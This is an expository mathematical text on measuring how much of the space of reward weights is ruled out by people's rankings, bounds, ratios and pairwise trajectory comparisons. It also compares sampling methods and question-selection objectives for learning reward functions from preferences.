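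*Counting linear extensions of restricted posets* (2018) proves that the problem stays #P-complete even for partial orders with only two levels, in which no feature both outweighs one feature and is outweighed by another. Kangas and colleagues offer faster methods when the statements link few of the features. Random sampling can estimate the share when exact counting takes too long.

### Answers that are not partial orders

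The answer "The most important feature is distance or speed" does not fix the order of any two features, so it is not a partial order, but we can still count the rankings that agree with it. Distance comes first in 6 of the 24 rankings and speed in another 6, so the answer leaves half of the space. With n features, it leaves 2/n. The remaining region is not convex, but this does not affect the count.

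Salo and Punkka treat a wider family of such answers, in which a person matches a set of features with a set of places. If she says that the top p features all belong to a set of k features, the share kept is

C(k, p)/C(n, p).

For example, "the two most important features are among distance, lane keeping and smoothness" is equivalent to "speed comes third or fourth", and keeps C(3, 2)/C(4, 2) = 3/6, or half. The region is convex only if k = p, meaning the person has named the top features exactly, or if the set contains all the features, in which case the answer rules nothing out.

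Answers like these are useful for groups whose members disagree. If one member thinks distance matters most and another thinks speed does, they can still agree that one of the two matters most. Punkka's 2012 thesis, *Rank-based information in multi-attribute decision and efficiency analysis*, which reprints the paper with Salo, cites several applications in which incomplete ordinal statements represented a group's preferences.

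The centre of a non-convex region can contradict the answer that produced the region. "Distance is the second most important feature" keeps 6 of the 24 pieces. Distance's weight averages 0.271 across these pieces, which is the centroid weight for second place. The other three features share the rest equally and average 0.243 each, so the centre ranks distance first. This cannot happen in a convex region, because the average of its weight vectors always satisfies the answer.

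Salo and Punkka avoid the problem by checking the corners of every remaining piece instead of just the centre. In a later model, Punkka describes the region with extra yes-or-no variables, so a person can combine incomplete rankings with numerical statements such as bounds. *Preference Programming with Incomplete Ordinal Information* (Punkka and Salo, 2004) also allows similar statements about the alternatives themselves. In the driving example, someone could say that two particular drives are among the best three.

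Two answers can also keep the same share of the space but differ in usefulness. With seven attributes, naming the most important one keeps 1/7 of the space, and so does naming three attributes that include the top two. Salo and Punkka tested both answers on 5,000 simulated decisions among five alternatives. Naming the most important attribute led to the best alternative in 72% of cases, but naming the three did so in only 64%, little better than the 60% for equal weights. This is probably because naming three attributes doesn't determine which of them matters most, so all three have the same average weight.

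## How much do bounds and ratios on the weights leave?

Counting orders no longer works once an answer contains a number. The answer "Distance matters at least twice as much as speed" cuts through all 12 pieces of the tetrahedron where distance outweighs speed and keeps only part of each. Generating the random weights another way, from independent random lifetimes, gives exact shares for bounds and ratios.

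### Weights as shares of lifetimes

Suppose every feature has a light bulb like those in Holst's proof, with an average life of one year. The lifetimes E₁, …, Eₙ are then independent exponential random variables, meaning that each exceeds s years with probability e^(−s). The weight of a feature is its bulb's share of the total:

wᵢ = Eᵢ/(E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ).

If the bulbs for speed, lane keeping, distance and smoothness last 0.5, 0.8, 2.0 and 0.7 years, the total is 4 years and the weights are 0.125, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.175.

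Weights generated in this way are uniform on the simplex. Because the lifetimes are independent, their joint probability density is the product of e^(−E₁), e^(−E₂) and so on, which equals e^(−total). This density depends only on the total, so all ways of dividing a given total among the bulbs are equally likely. *The infinite-dimensional extended Bloch representation* (Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) gives this standard proof in a setting where random points in a simplex determine the outcome of a quantum measurement.

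Lifetimes are easier to work with than weights because they are independent, whereas a high weight for one feature leaves less for the others. When a statement only compares weights with each other, the total lifetime cancels, so w₃ ≥ 2w₁ means the same as E₃ ≥ 2E₁. The lifetimes also have no memory, so the remaining lifetime of a bulb that has burned for a year has the same distribution as the lifetime of a new one. This property simplifies most of the calculations below, and *Random volumes in d-dimensional polytopes* (2020) uses it to describe random points in part of a simplex.

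### Ratios between two weights

With only two bulbs, the simplex is a line segment, so each bulb's share of their combined lifetime is uniform between 0 and 1. "Distance matters at least r times as much as speed" means that speed has at most 1/(1 + r) of the weight the two features have together. The share kept is therefore

1/(1 + r).

For r = 1, this fraction is one half. Requiring one feature to have at least twice the weight of another leaves a third of the possible weightings (a reduction of 1.58 bits), and requiring at least three times the weight leaves a quarter (2 bits). These fractions don't depend on how many other features there are.

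Bounding the ratio of two weights between a and b keeps 1/(1 + a) − 1/(1 + b) of the simplex. For example, the statement that distance matters "between two and three times as much" as speed keeps 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 of it. This provides 3.58 bits of information, the same as naming the top two of four features in order. The upper limit contributes 2 of these bits, because very large ratios are common under a uniform prior. For instance, distance has more than ten times the weight of speed in 1/11 of the simplex.

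If two ratios concern separate pairs of features, the fractions of possible weights they keep multiply, as with comparisons, but ratios that share a feature can overlap. Suppose distance matters at least twice as much as speed and at least twice as much as lane keeping. The distance bulb must last at least twice as long as the longer-lasting of the other two. The first of those two fails after half a year on average, and the other, being as good as new, lasts another year on average. Twice the longer lifetime is therefore one ordinary lifetime plus double another. The distance bulb outlasts the ordinary lifetime with probability 1/2 and, if it does, also outlasts the doubled one with probability 1/3. The two statements together therefore keep 1/6 of the possible weights, rather than the 1/9 that multiplying their separate fractions would give.

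### Lower bounds

"Distance deserves at least half of the total weight" means that distance weighs at least as much as the other three features combined. If the distance bulb burns while the other three are lit one after another, it outlasts the first with probability 1/2. A bulb that is still burning has the same chance of lasting any further length of time as a new one, so it also outlasts the second and the third with probability 1/2 each. The statement therefore keeps 1/8 of the possible weightings, a reduction of 3 bits.

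If the lower bound is L instead of a half, distance must have at least L/(1 − L) times the combined weight of the others. The calculation is the same, except that the other bulbs' lifetimes are multiplied by this ratio. The distance bulb then outlasts each of them with probability 1 − L, so the share kept is (1 − L)^(n−1).

Several lower bounds at once are just as easy. If every feature deserves at least 0.1, set aside 0.1 for each and divide the remaining 0.6 freely. The possible weights form a copy of the tetrahedron with edges 0.6 times as long, so the share kept is 0.6³ = 0.216, or 2.21 bits. In general, lower bounds that sum to L keep

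(1 − L)^(n−1),

and no weights satisfy them if L is more than 1.

The share depends only on the sum of the bounds. "Distance deserves at least 40%" keeps 0.216, the same as a bound of 0.1 on every feature. The bound on distance leaves a copy of the tetrahedron in the distance corner, whose centre gives distance 0.55 and the other features 0.15 each. The bounds of 0.1 leave a copy in the middle, centred on equal weights.

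For the same reduction in volume, lower bounds also shorten the region more than a ranking does. Either of these two answers reduces the longest distance within the region from 1.41 to 0.85. A full ranking of four features reduces it to 0.87, although it provides more than twice as many bits. This is because lower bounds shrink the tetrahedron equally in every direction, while a ranking mostly makes it thinner.

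### Upper bounds

An upper bound on one weight removes exactly the part that a lower bound at the same level would keep. "Distance deserves at most u" therefore keeps

1 − (1 − u)^(n−1).

With four features, the same number can be worth a lot as a lower bound and almost nothing as an upper bound:

| Level | At least this much: share kept | Bits | At most this much: share kept | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
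| 10% | 0.729 | 0.46 | 0.271 | 1.88 |
| 25% | 0.422 | 1.25 | 0.578 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 3.00 | 0.875 | 0.19 |
| 75% | 0.016 | 6.00 | 0.984 | 0.02 |

The asymmetry arises because the weights must sum to 1. Four weights average 25%, and at most one can exceed 50%, so a weight above 50% is rare, and learning that distance's weight is below 50% rules out little. With ten features, learning that a weight is at least half gives 9 bits, while learning that it is at most half gives 0.003 bits.

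Someone choosing a question doesn't know which answer will come back, so the question should be judged by the information it gives on average. Asking whether distance deserves at least half of the weight gives 3 bits an eighth of the time and 0.19 bits otherwise, an average of 0.54 bits. A yes-or-no question gives a full bit on average only if the two answers are equally likely, which happens at a level of 20.6% for four features and 7.4% for ten. Levels that sound moderate, such as a half, are therefore poor choices for a question about a single feature.

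Several upper bounds need more care because the parts that they remove can overlap. Suppose distance deserves at most 50% and speed at most 30%. With four features, distance exceeds its bound in 0.5³ = 0.125 of the space and speed exceeds its bound in 0.7³ = 0.343. Subtracting both removes the overlap twice, so we add it back once. There, distance has more than 0.5 and speed more than 0.3. These act as lower bounds with a sum of 0.8, so the overlap is 0.2³ = 0.008. The share kept is

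1 − 0.125 − 0.343 + 0.008 = 0.540.

This method is called inclusion and exclusion. With more bounds, it subtracts the single terms, adds the pairs, subtracts the triples, and so on. Any group of bounds with a sum of 1 or more contributes nothing, because its features cannot all exceed their bounds. Fried (2021) states the general formula in *The restrictiveness of the hazard rate order*.

If all four weights have the same upper bound, the terms of each kind are equal:

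- At most 50% each: 1 − 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5, or 1 bit.
- At most 40% each: 1 − 4 × 0.6³ + 6 × 0.2³ = 0.184, or 2.44 bits.
- At most 30% each: 1 − 4 × 0.7³ + 6 × 0.4³ − 4 × 0.1³ = 0.008, or 6.97 bits.

A 30% limit on one feature gives only 0.61 bits, but four such limits together give 6.97 bits, almost three times the total if each is counted separately. Upper bounds reinforce each other because any weight that one feature cannot have must go to another. The four limits add up to 120% and the weights to 100%, so the weights must fall short of their limits by exactly 20% in total. The remaining region is an upside-down copy of the tetrahedron with edges 0.2 times as long, so it again has 0.2³ = 0.008 of the volume.

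Fried traces the formula for a shared upper bound to an exercise that Whitworth published in 1897, and notes that others rediscovered it many times. Holst connects it to the problem of whether arcs placed at random on a circle cover it. They do if no gap between neighbouring starting points is longer than an arc, so four arcs, each 40% of the circumference, cover the circle with probability 0.184.

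When an answer contains both lower and upper bounds, we can calculate the share of weightings that remain by applying the lower bounds first and rescaling. Suppose each of four weights is between 0.1 and 0.4. Giving each feature its minimum of 0.1 leaves 0.6 to divide, and each feature can take at most 0.3 of that, or half. The lower bounds keep 0.216 of the possible weightings and the upper bounds keep half of those, so the remaining share is 0.108, a reduction of 3.21 bits.

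### Bounds combined with a ranking

If the lower bound is the same for every feature, the 24 orders still divide the smaller tetrahedron equally. A full ranking together with "every feature deserves at least 0.1" therefore keeps 0.216/24 = 0.009 of the space, which gives 6.80 bits. The bound adds 2.21 bits whether it comes before or after the ranking. Once the person has ranked speed last, they can state the same bound more briefly as "speed deserves at least 0.1", because every other feature's weight is at least as high as speed's. Without the ranking, that shorter statement gives only 0.46 bits.

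The reverse happens at the top of the ranking. "Distance deserves at least 40%" gives 2.21 bits on its own, but adds only 0.29 bits once the person has ranked distance first. Given that ranking, the bound fails only if no weight reaches 40%. This is true of 0.184 of the space and, by symmetry, of the same share of each ranked region, so the bound keeps 0.816 of the region where it applies. At least at these levels, someone who already has a ranking and can ask for one bound learns much more from a minimum for the bottom feature than from one for the top feature.

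### Rankings with a minimum ratio

A person may also be able to say that each feature matters at least twice as much as the next. As in the determinant proof, it helps to number the features by rank, so that E₁ belongs to distance, E₂ to lane keeping, E₃ to smoothness and E₄ to speed. Let Y₄ be the lifetime of the speed bulb, and let each other Y be the amount by which a bulb exceeds its minimum:

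E₄ = Y₄, E₃ = 2E₄ + Y₃, E₂ = 2E₃ + Y₂, E₁ = 2E₂ + Y₁.

The ranking with its ratios holds exactly when no Y is negative. An extra year for smoothness forces two more years for lane keeping and four more for distance, so it adds seven years to the total. The same reasoning for the other features gives

total = Y₁ + 3Y₂ + 7Y₃ + 15Y₄.

The density of the lifetimes is e^(−total), which splits into a separate factor for each Y. The change from E to Y does not alter volumes, and the area under e^(−mY) for positive Y is 1/m. The share kept is therefore

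1/(1 × 3 × 7 × 15) = 1/315,

or 8.30 bits, against 4.58 for the ranking alone. Only 24/315, or 7.6%, of the people who would give the ranking could also truthfully add the ratios, if the uniform prior is right.

The general formula allows a different minimum ratio at each step. If the feature in place k matters at least rₖ times as much as the one in place k + 1, then

share kept = 1/(m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ), where m₁ = 1 and mₖ₊₁ = 1 + rₖmₖ.

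Here mₖ is the number of years that one extra year in place k adds to the total. When every ratio is 1, the m's are 1, 2, …, n and the formula gives 1/n! again.

A minimum ratio between two adjacent features narrows the possible weights more near the top of the ranking than near the bottom. If only distance and lane keeping have a minimum ratio of two, the m's are 1, 3, 4 and 5, so the share kept is 1/60. This is 40% of the ranked region, or 1.32 bits beyond the ranking. If only smoothness and speed have that minimum ratio, the m's are 1, 2, 3 and 7, so the share kept is 1/42. This is 57% of the ranked region, or 0.81 bits. The ratio for smoothness and speed rules out less because the lowest weight is often less than half of the one above it anyway.

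For four features with the same minimum ratio at every step, the figures are:

| Minimum ratio | Share kept | Bits | Lowest possible weight for distance | Highest possible weight for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ranking only) | 1/24 | 4.58 | 25% | 25% |
| 1.5 | about 1/96 | 6.59 | 42% | 12% |
| 2 | 1/315 | 8.30 | 53% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 1/2,080 | 11.02 | 67.5% | 2.5% |

Minimum ratios also shorten the region, because they exclude the near-equal weights that a ranking allows. With a minimum ratio of two, the longest distance across the region is 0.56, compared with 0.87 for the ranking. People whose weights lie in this smaller region can still prefer different drives. Of the two drives compared under the full ranking, people prefer the one with the high distance score if they give distance more than two thirds of the weight. A minimum ratio of three guarantees that much weight on distance,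 but a minimum ratio of two does not.

The same construction produces random weights that satisfy the ratios. Dividing four randomly drawn lifetimes by 1, 3, 7 and 15 gives the Y's. The E's are then built up from speed to distance, and dividing each E by their sum gives the weights. Jain, Kwan and Michelen (2024), in *Entangled states are typically incomparable*, use the version in which every ratio is 1 to prove how rarely a particular relation holds between two sorted random weight vectors.

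### Estimating the share when no formula fits

People may mix kinds of answer, for example by ranking three of seven features, giving a ratio between two others and putting an upper limit on another. No simple formula covers every such mixture. Ge, Ma and Zhang (2014), in *A Fast and Practical Method to Estimate Volumes of Convex Polytopes*, note that calculating the exact volume of a region with flat sides is #P-hard, so it is at least as hard as counting the rankings that agree with a partial order. They add that the programs available at the time could handle only about ten dimensions in reasonable time.

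Rejection sampling, the draw-and-discard method from the drive B example, works for any mixture but becomes inaccurate when the region is small. A full ranking of seven features is a useful test because we know its share is 1/5,040. A million draws land in the region about 198 times, and the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of that number, or 7%. Reducing the error to 1% takes about 50 million draws. For a full ranking of ten features, a million draws would probably miss the region altogether. But a 7% error in the share is only about 0.1 bits, so a rough estimate is often good enough for comparing answers.

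We can often avoid most of the rejections by handling some of the constraints with a formula. *Generating Random Vectors satisfying Linear and Nonlinear Constraints* (2025) explains that a uniform sample from one simplex stays uniform when we stretch, shrink or shift it to fit another. For lower bounds, we can therefore multiply each random vector by 1 minus the sum of the bounds, then add the bounds, without rejecting any samples. A full ranking needs no rejections either, because we can sort each vector into the required order.

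If someone ranks seven features and says the top one should get at most 30% of the weight, about 1/19,200 of the space remains. Plain rejection sampling would accept about 52 of a million draws, so its estimate of this share would have an error of 14%. If we first sort the weights in each draw to match the ranking, about 262,000 draws also satisfy the upper bound. Multiplying that fraction of the million draws by 1/5,040 gives the share with an error below 0.2%.

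Any region with flat sides also splits into simplices. *DBSOP* (2022) describes a method that picks one of these simplices with probability proportional to its volume and then draws a uniform point inside it. The number of simplices grows too fast for this to work with many features. In the paper's test, the method used almost all of the computer's 32 gigabytes of memory at ten dimensions.

### Hit-and-run

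Hit-and-run avoids both rejections and splitting by moving around inside the region. Tervonen, van Valkenhoef and colleagues (2013), in *Hit-And-Run enables efficient weight generation for simulation-based multiple criteria decision analysis*, applied it to weights because efficient methods existed for complete rankings but not for imprecise ratios or for mixtures of constraints. It works as follows:

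1. Start from a weight vector inside the feasible region.
2. Choose a random direction in which the weights still sum to 1, so that some features gain what others lose.
3. Follow the line both ways until it reaches the boundary of the region.
4. Move to a uniformly random point between the two boundary points.
5. Repeat from the new point.

For example, suppose distance matters at least twice as much as speed, and the starting weights are 0.1 for speed, 0.2 for lane keeping, 0.4 for distance and 0.3 for smoothness. One possible direction moves weight from distance to speed. Speed's weight can fall by at most 0.1, when it reaches zero, and rise by at most 0.067, when distance has exactly twice its weight. If the random number between −0.1 and 0.067 is −0.04, the new weights are 0.06, 0.2, 0.44 and 0.3. Most random directions change all four weights, but the calculation is the same.

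In the long run the points spread uniformly over the region, but each lies close to the one before. The usual remedy is thinning, which means keeping only every kth point. Tervonen and colleagues found that (n − 1)³ steps per point are enough for n features, which is 27 steps for four features and 729 for ten. Ten thousand usable points for ten features therefore take about 7.3 million steps. In a speed test by Ge and colleagues, 10 million steps in ten dimensions took 14 seconds with fully random directions and 6 seconds with directions along the coordinate axes, which also gave more accurate volumes.

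van Valkenhoef, Tervonen and Postmus (2014), in *Notes on 'hit-and-run enables efficient weight generation'*, later corrected a flaw in one of the original methods for finding a starting point. They also extended hit-and-run to exact statements, such as "distance matters exactly twice as much as speed". Such a statement leaves a slice with no volume, but it is still possible to draw weights from the slice and see how much they vary.

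### Multiplying through nested regions

Hit-and-run produces points inside a region but does not give the region's volume. To estimate the share of the original volume that the answers keep, we can add them one at a time. At each stage, we draw points from the current region and find the fraction that satisfies the next answer. We then multiply these fractions together. If a single answer keeps very little, we can add it in steps. With ten features, requiring one feature to have at least half the weight keeps only 1/512 of the volume. Raising the bound to 20%, then 35%, then 50% keeps about 13%, 15% and 9% of the volume left by the previous step.

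The ranking of seven features breaks into six comparisons of neighbours, from "the top feature outweighs the second" down to "the sixth outweighs the seventh". Applied in that order, they keep 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7 of the weights left by the earlier ones, and each fraction is easy to estimate. If we divide a million independent points equally among the six stages, the relative error of the product is about 1.1%, compared with 7% for plain rejection.

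Points from hit-and-run take more computation, however. For seven features, the thinning rule requires 216 steps per point, so reaching an error of 7% through nested regions takes about 5.4 million steps, compared with a million draws for plain rejection. For ten features, nested regions take about 59 million steps, compared with 720 million draws. By this count, nested regions start to need less computation for a full ranking at nine features. The better method depends on how small the region is, so plain rejection may still suit a few weak answers about twenty features.

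Ge and colleagues use a version of the nested approach, which they credit to Dyer, Frieze and Kannan. They take the part of the region inside each ball in a series, where every ball has twice the volume of the last, so no part can be more than twice as large as the one before it. They start with the whole region and work inwards so they can reuse points that also fall in the next part, which reduced the running time by over 70% in many cases. In repeated tests with 10 to 40 dimensions, 95% of the estimates fell within about 11% of the average, an error of less than a fifth of a bit.

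## How much does a comparison of two trajectories remove?

For a difference vector with entries d₁, …, dₙ, a preference between two trajectories keeps the weights with

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ ≥ 0.

The preference for drive B removed one corner of the tetrahedron, and the volume of that corner was easy to find. Many other cuts separate two corners from the other two, leaving shapes whose volumes are harder to find. We can still use random lifetimes to calculate the exact share of the volume that these cuts remove.

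### The share for any pair

With three features, a difference vector of (3, −1, −2), in tenths of each feature's scale, means that the preferred drive is better on speed but worse on lane keeping and distance. Weights fit this preference if 3E₁ ≥ E₂ + 2E₃, so the speed bulb must outlast a third of the lane-keeping bulb's lifetime followed by two thirds of the distance bulb's. It survives the first period with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4. If it does, it is as good as new, so it survives the second with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. The comparison therefore keeps 3/4 × 3/5 = 9/20 of the weight space, which corresponds to 1.15 bits of information.

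When dᵢ is the only positive entry, each other entry dₖ contributes a factor of dᵢ/(dᵢ − dₖ) in this way. With two positive entries, a and b, the combined lifetime aE₁ + bE₂ no longer behaves like that of a single bulb. But the probability that it exceeds a length t is

a/(a − b) × e^(−t/a) + b/(b − a) × e^(−t/b),

which is a combination of the probabilities for two single bulbs. The coefficients have the same form as the factors for the negative entries, and the pattern continues for more positive entries. If all the entries are different, the result is

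share kept = Σ dᵢ^(n−1) / ∏ (dᵢ − dₖ),

where the sum runs over the positive entries dᵢ and each product runs over all the other entries dₖ.

Suppose the preferred drive is 0.4 better on speed and 0.2 better on smoothness, but 0.1 worse on lane keeping and 0.3 worse on distance. The speed term is 0.4³/(0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.914. The smoothness term is 0.2³/(−0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5) = −0.267. The terms add up to a share of 0.648.

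If one trajectory is better on every feature, preferring it removes nothing, because all non-negative weights agree with that answer. For (3, 2, 1), the terms in the formula are 4.5, −4 and 0.5, which add up to 1, so all the weights remain. Such pairs are common when there are few features. If each feature independently favours either trajectory with equal probability, half of all pairs with two features are of this kind, and an eighth of those with four.

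The table lists some pairs for the driving example, with entries in the order speed, lane keeping, distance, smoothness. The last column weights each answer's bits by that answer's probability under the uniform prior.

| Difference vector | Share kept | Bits for this answer | Bits for the opposite answer | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.4, −0.1, −0.3, 0.2) | 0.648 | 0.63 | 1.50 | 0.94 |
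| (−0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1), drive B over A | 0.719 | 0.48 | 1.83 | 0.86 |
| (−1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.125 | 3.00 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1) | 1.000 | 0.00 | cannot occur | 0.00 |

### Where the formula comes from, and ties

The same formula appears in finance. Calès, Chalkis and Emiris (2021), in *The cross-sectional distribution of portfolio returns and applications*, score a portfolio by the percentage of all possible portfolios it outperforms. Without short selling, portfolio weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the possible portfolios also form a simplex, and the asset returns take the place of the feature differences. Their formula, which they credit to Pouchkarev (2005), becomes the one above when the portfolio's return is set to zero and each asset's return to −dₖ.

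Mathematicians already had a more general result. Gerber (1981), in *The Volume Cut Off a Simplex by a Half-Space*, gives the volume for a simplex of any shape and credits 1973 papers by Varsi and by Ali. Lasserre (2014), in *Volume of Slices and Sections of the Simplex in Closed Form*, proves the formula with Laplace transforms. The lifetime argument also has a precedent in *Practical volume computation of structured convex bodies* (2018), which notes that the volume follows from the distribution of a weighted sum of exponential variables.

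The formula divides by zero when two positive entries are equal. This happens with drives A and B, because B is 0.1 better on both lane keeping and smoothness. We can avoid this by applying the formula to the opposite answer, which has only one positive entry, 0.3 for speed. That answer keeps 0.3³/(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 9/32, so the preference for drive B keeps 1 − 9/32 = 23/32, as before.

Varsi's algorithm handles ties on both sides. When the preferred trajectory is worse on only one feature, the algorithm starts from v = 0 and takes in the gains one at a time, replacing v with

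(loss × v + gain)/(loss + gain).

With drive B's loss of 0.3 and its gains of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, v becomes 0.25, then 0.625, then 0.719, which is 23/32. Each step compares how long two bulbs last, one for the new gain and one for the loss. If the gain's bulb lasts longer, the gains exceed the loss. If it fails first, the loss's bulb has the same distribution of remaining life as a new one, and that remaining life is compared with the gains already counted. With several losses, the algorithm keeps one value of v for each, and the work grows with n². Calès and colleagues found that the direct formula becomes numerically unreliable at about 20 assets, while Varsi's algorithm handled 1,000 assets in under 4 milliseconds.

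### Importance statements are comparisons too

The statement "distance matters more than speed" has the same effect as a preference between two imagined drives that are identical except that one has an extra unit of distance and the other an extra unit of speed. Choosing the drive with more distance gives the difference vector (−1, 0, 1, 0) and the inequality w₃ ≥ w₁. The size of one unit depends on how the designer scaled the features.

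If the two differences have unequal sizes, the comparison tests the ratio between the two features' weights. Suppose one drive is 0.3 better on distance and 0.6 worse on speed. Someone who prefers it gives distance at least twice the weight of speed, which leaves a third of the space, as any answer that sets this minimum ratio does. An ordinary pair, such as drives A and B, differs on all four features, so comparing them tests a mixture of trade-offs that is harder to put into words.

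Restricting comparisons to pairs of trajectories that differ in only two features does not weaken the cuts. For any two features and any feasible region, there is a ratio of the features' weights that half of the region's volume exceeds, and an imagined pair whose feature differences are chosen to match that ratio cuts the region in half. It is hard to find the ratio and, with real trajectories, to find two that match on every other feature.

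*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses imagined pairs of this kind. Two copies of a language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, agree on a small set of features and guess the range of each. A program then makes up trajectories by drawing feature totals at random from those ranges. Among pairs that differ in at most two features, it selects the one on which the remaining candidate rewards disagree most. A labeller states a preference, and the process repeats.

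When the labeller makes no errors, the program scores disagreement over a pair of trajectories by finding the highest and lowest reward differences that any feasible weight vector gives the pair. If one is positive and the other negative, the score is the gap between them. Otherwise every feasible weight vector ranks the pair the same way, and the score is zero.

Before anything has narrowed the weight simplex, and with every feature scaled from 0 to 1, the gap is largest when one trajectory has the best level of one feature and the other has the best level of another. The rule would therefore first select a comparison that shows which of two features matters more. But a larger gap doesn't always mean that a comparison removes more volume. A pair with differences of 1 and −0.1 has a gap of 1.1 and gives 0.44 bits on average, while a pair with differences of 0.5 and −0.5 has a gap of 1 and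 gives a full bit.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to a simulated diabetes patient and controlling self-driving cars on a motorway. Each task had two true reward functions to recover. They measured how closely the learned reward's ranking of 500 real trajectories matched the true reward's ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. With 2,000 noisy answers simulated from the true rewards, the method scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the lockdown task and 0.74 and 0.71 on the insulin task.

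As an alternative, a language model wrote the reward function directly from a detailed description of the true one. This scored 0.58 on the second lockdown reward, and 0.21 and 0.84 on the insulin rewards. It beat comparisons on the second traffic reward, 1.00 to 0.90. Comparisons therefore helped most where direct writing failed. In a further test, a language model labelled the pairs from a description that a careful person might write. Comparisons then scored 0.85 and 0.89 on the insulin rewards, against 0.27 and 0.79 for direct writing.

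The experiments included neither unrestricted pairs nor human labellers, so these results do not show that two-feature pairs are easier to judge. The two-feature limit was chosen in advance, on the hypothesis that a labeller reasons more reliably about one or two differences. People may also struggle with imagined trajectories that could never happen.

### When answers are noisy

Doubling every entry of the difference vector doubles the repeated factors in both the numerator and denominator of each fraction, so the share kept does not change. Without noise, a pair of drives with differences of (−0.003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.001) would be just as informative as drives A and B. In practice, hardly anyone could tell the drives in that pair apart.

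Reward learning usually allows for this with a model in which people choose the better trajectory more reliably when the difference in reward is large:

P(B preferred | w) = 1/(1 + e^(−(R(B) − R(A)))).

With the weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2), drive B scores 0.1 higher, and the model predicts that the person prefers it 52.5% of the time. With weights ten times as large, it scores 1 higher, and the predicted rate rises to 73%. The overall size of the weights, which made no difference to error-free preferences, now determines how reliable the answers are.

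Sadigh and colleagues chose their questions to suit this setting. Their method synthesised pairs of trajectories that obey the dynamics of the car, and selected the pair with the highest expected value of

1 − P(answer | weights).

If people answer without error, P(answer | weights) is 1 for weights that agree with the answer and 0 for the rest, so the average of 1 − P(answer | weights) over the candidates is the fraction of the volume that the answer removes. When answers are noisy, each candidate keeps a fraction P(answer | weights) of its probability, so none disappears entirely. The "volume removed" is then the total probability lost before the remainder is scaled back up to 1.

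Let p be the probability, averaged over all the candidates, that the person picks the first trajectory. Picking the first removes 1 − p and picking the second removes p, so the expected removal is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p). This is largest, at 1/2, when both answers are equally likely. If answers are error-free, p is the share of the region kept when the person picks the first trajectory, and the best question halves the region. With noise, the two answers can be equally likely because the person is guessing.

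### Two identical trajectories

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Asking Easy Questions* that a pair of identical trajectories maximises the volume-removal objective, even though comparing them provides no information. Whatever the weights, a person who sees the same trajectory twice picks each copy with probability 1/2. The average p is therefore also 1/2, which maximises 2p(1 − p). But either answer halves every candidate's probability, so rescaling restores the original distribution.

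The method had worked in practice because its search for the best pair usually stopped at a local maximum, which was often more informative than the global maximum.

Bıyık and colleagues replaced the objective with information gain, which is the expected number of bits that the answer gives about the weights:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights).

Here H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. H(answer) is high when the robot cannot predict the answer. The subtracted term is high when the person would hesitate even though she knows her own weights. The best question is therefore one whose answer the robot cannot predict but the person finds easy to give.

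Suppose half of the candidates favour the first trajectory and half favour the other, with different degrees of confidence:

| Chance of picking the favoured trajectory | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (identical trajectories) | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.03 bits |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1 bit |

Volume removal rates all four pairs equally. Information gain rates them by what the answers reveal, and takes about the same amount of computation.

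In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated settings: an abstract control problem, a car, a robot that tosses objects into baskets and a robot arm that reaches around obstacles. They drew 100 random sets of true weights, simulated noisy answers and chose each question from 500,000 candidate pairs. Information gain led to faster learning of the weights in all four settings. It also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, though only slightly fewer than random questions. Adding an "about equal" option helped volume removal, because identical trajectories no longer maximised its objective, but learning was still faster with information gain.

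They then ran studies with 15 people in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 people with a real robot arm. Participants first ranked the features in plain language, to encourage consistent answers, and then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order. On a seven-point scale, they rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). Volume removal more often produced pairs that participants could not tell apart, and the difference was significant in both simulations. At the end of the two simulations, participants saw a trajectory from each method, optimised for the weights it had learned, and they significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The groups were small, but the results agree with the simulations and with the proof.

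The paper also subtracts a penalty from the information gain, such as one for the time a question takes, and stops asking when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. One penalty in the experiments favoured pairs in which one feature differs more than all the others, since these may be easier to interpret. Taken to the extreme, this would be self-defeating on the weight simplex, because a pair that differs in only one feature has an obvious answer and removes nothing.

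### What each answer guarantees

A comparison has two possible answers, so it gives at most one bit of information on average, and noise can only reduce what the best question gives. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) use this limit in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* to argue that a comparison is much less informative than a demonstration. A single unlikely answer can still give more than one bit, as a preference for drive A would have done.

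The same paper weakens two earlier guarantees about choosing one question at a time. Sadigh and colleagues showed that, for volume removal, this approach comes close to the best possible sequence of questions. But their proof concerns the probability removed before the remaining probability is rescaled, so it reveals little about how fast the robot learns. The 2019 paper claimed a similar guarantee for information gain. That guarantee would require questions to have diminishing returns even when each one depends on the answers so far, and the 2020 paper notes that information gain lacks this property.

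For error-free answers, there is a firmer guarantee from geometry. Choose a pair whose plane passes through the centroid of the feasible region, so that a person with those average weights would be indifferent between the two trajectories. Grünbaum's inequality, as *An improved stability result for Grünbaum’s inequality* (2024) states it, then ensures that each side of the plane contains at least

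(m/(m + 1))^m

of the volume, where m is the dimension of the region. For n weights that sum to 1, m is n − 1. The fraction falls as m grows but always stays above 1/e, or 36.8%. Either answer therefore removes more than 36.8% of the region and gives at least 0.66 bits.

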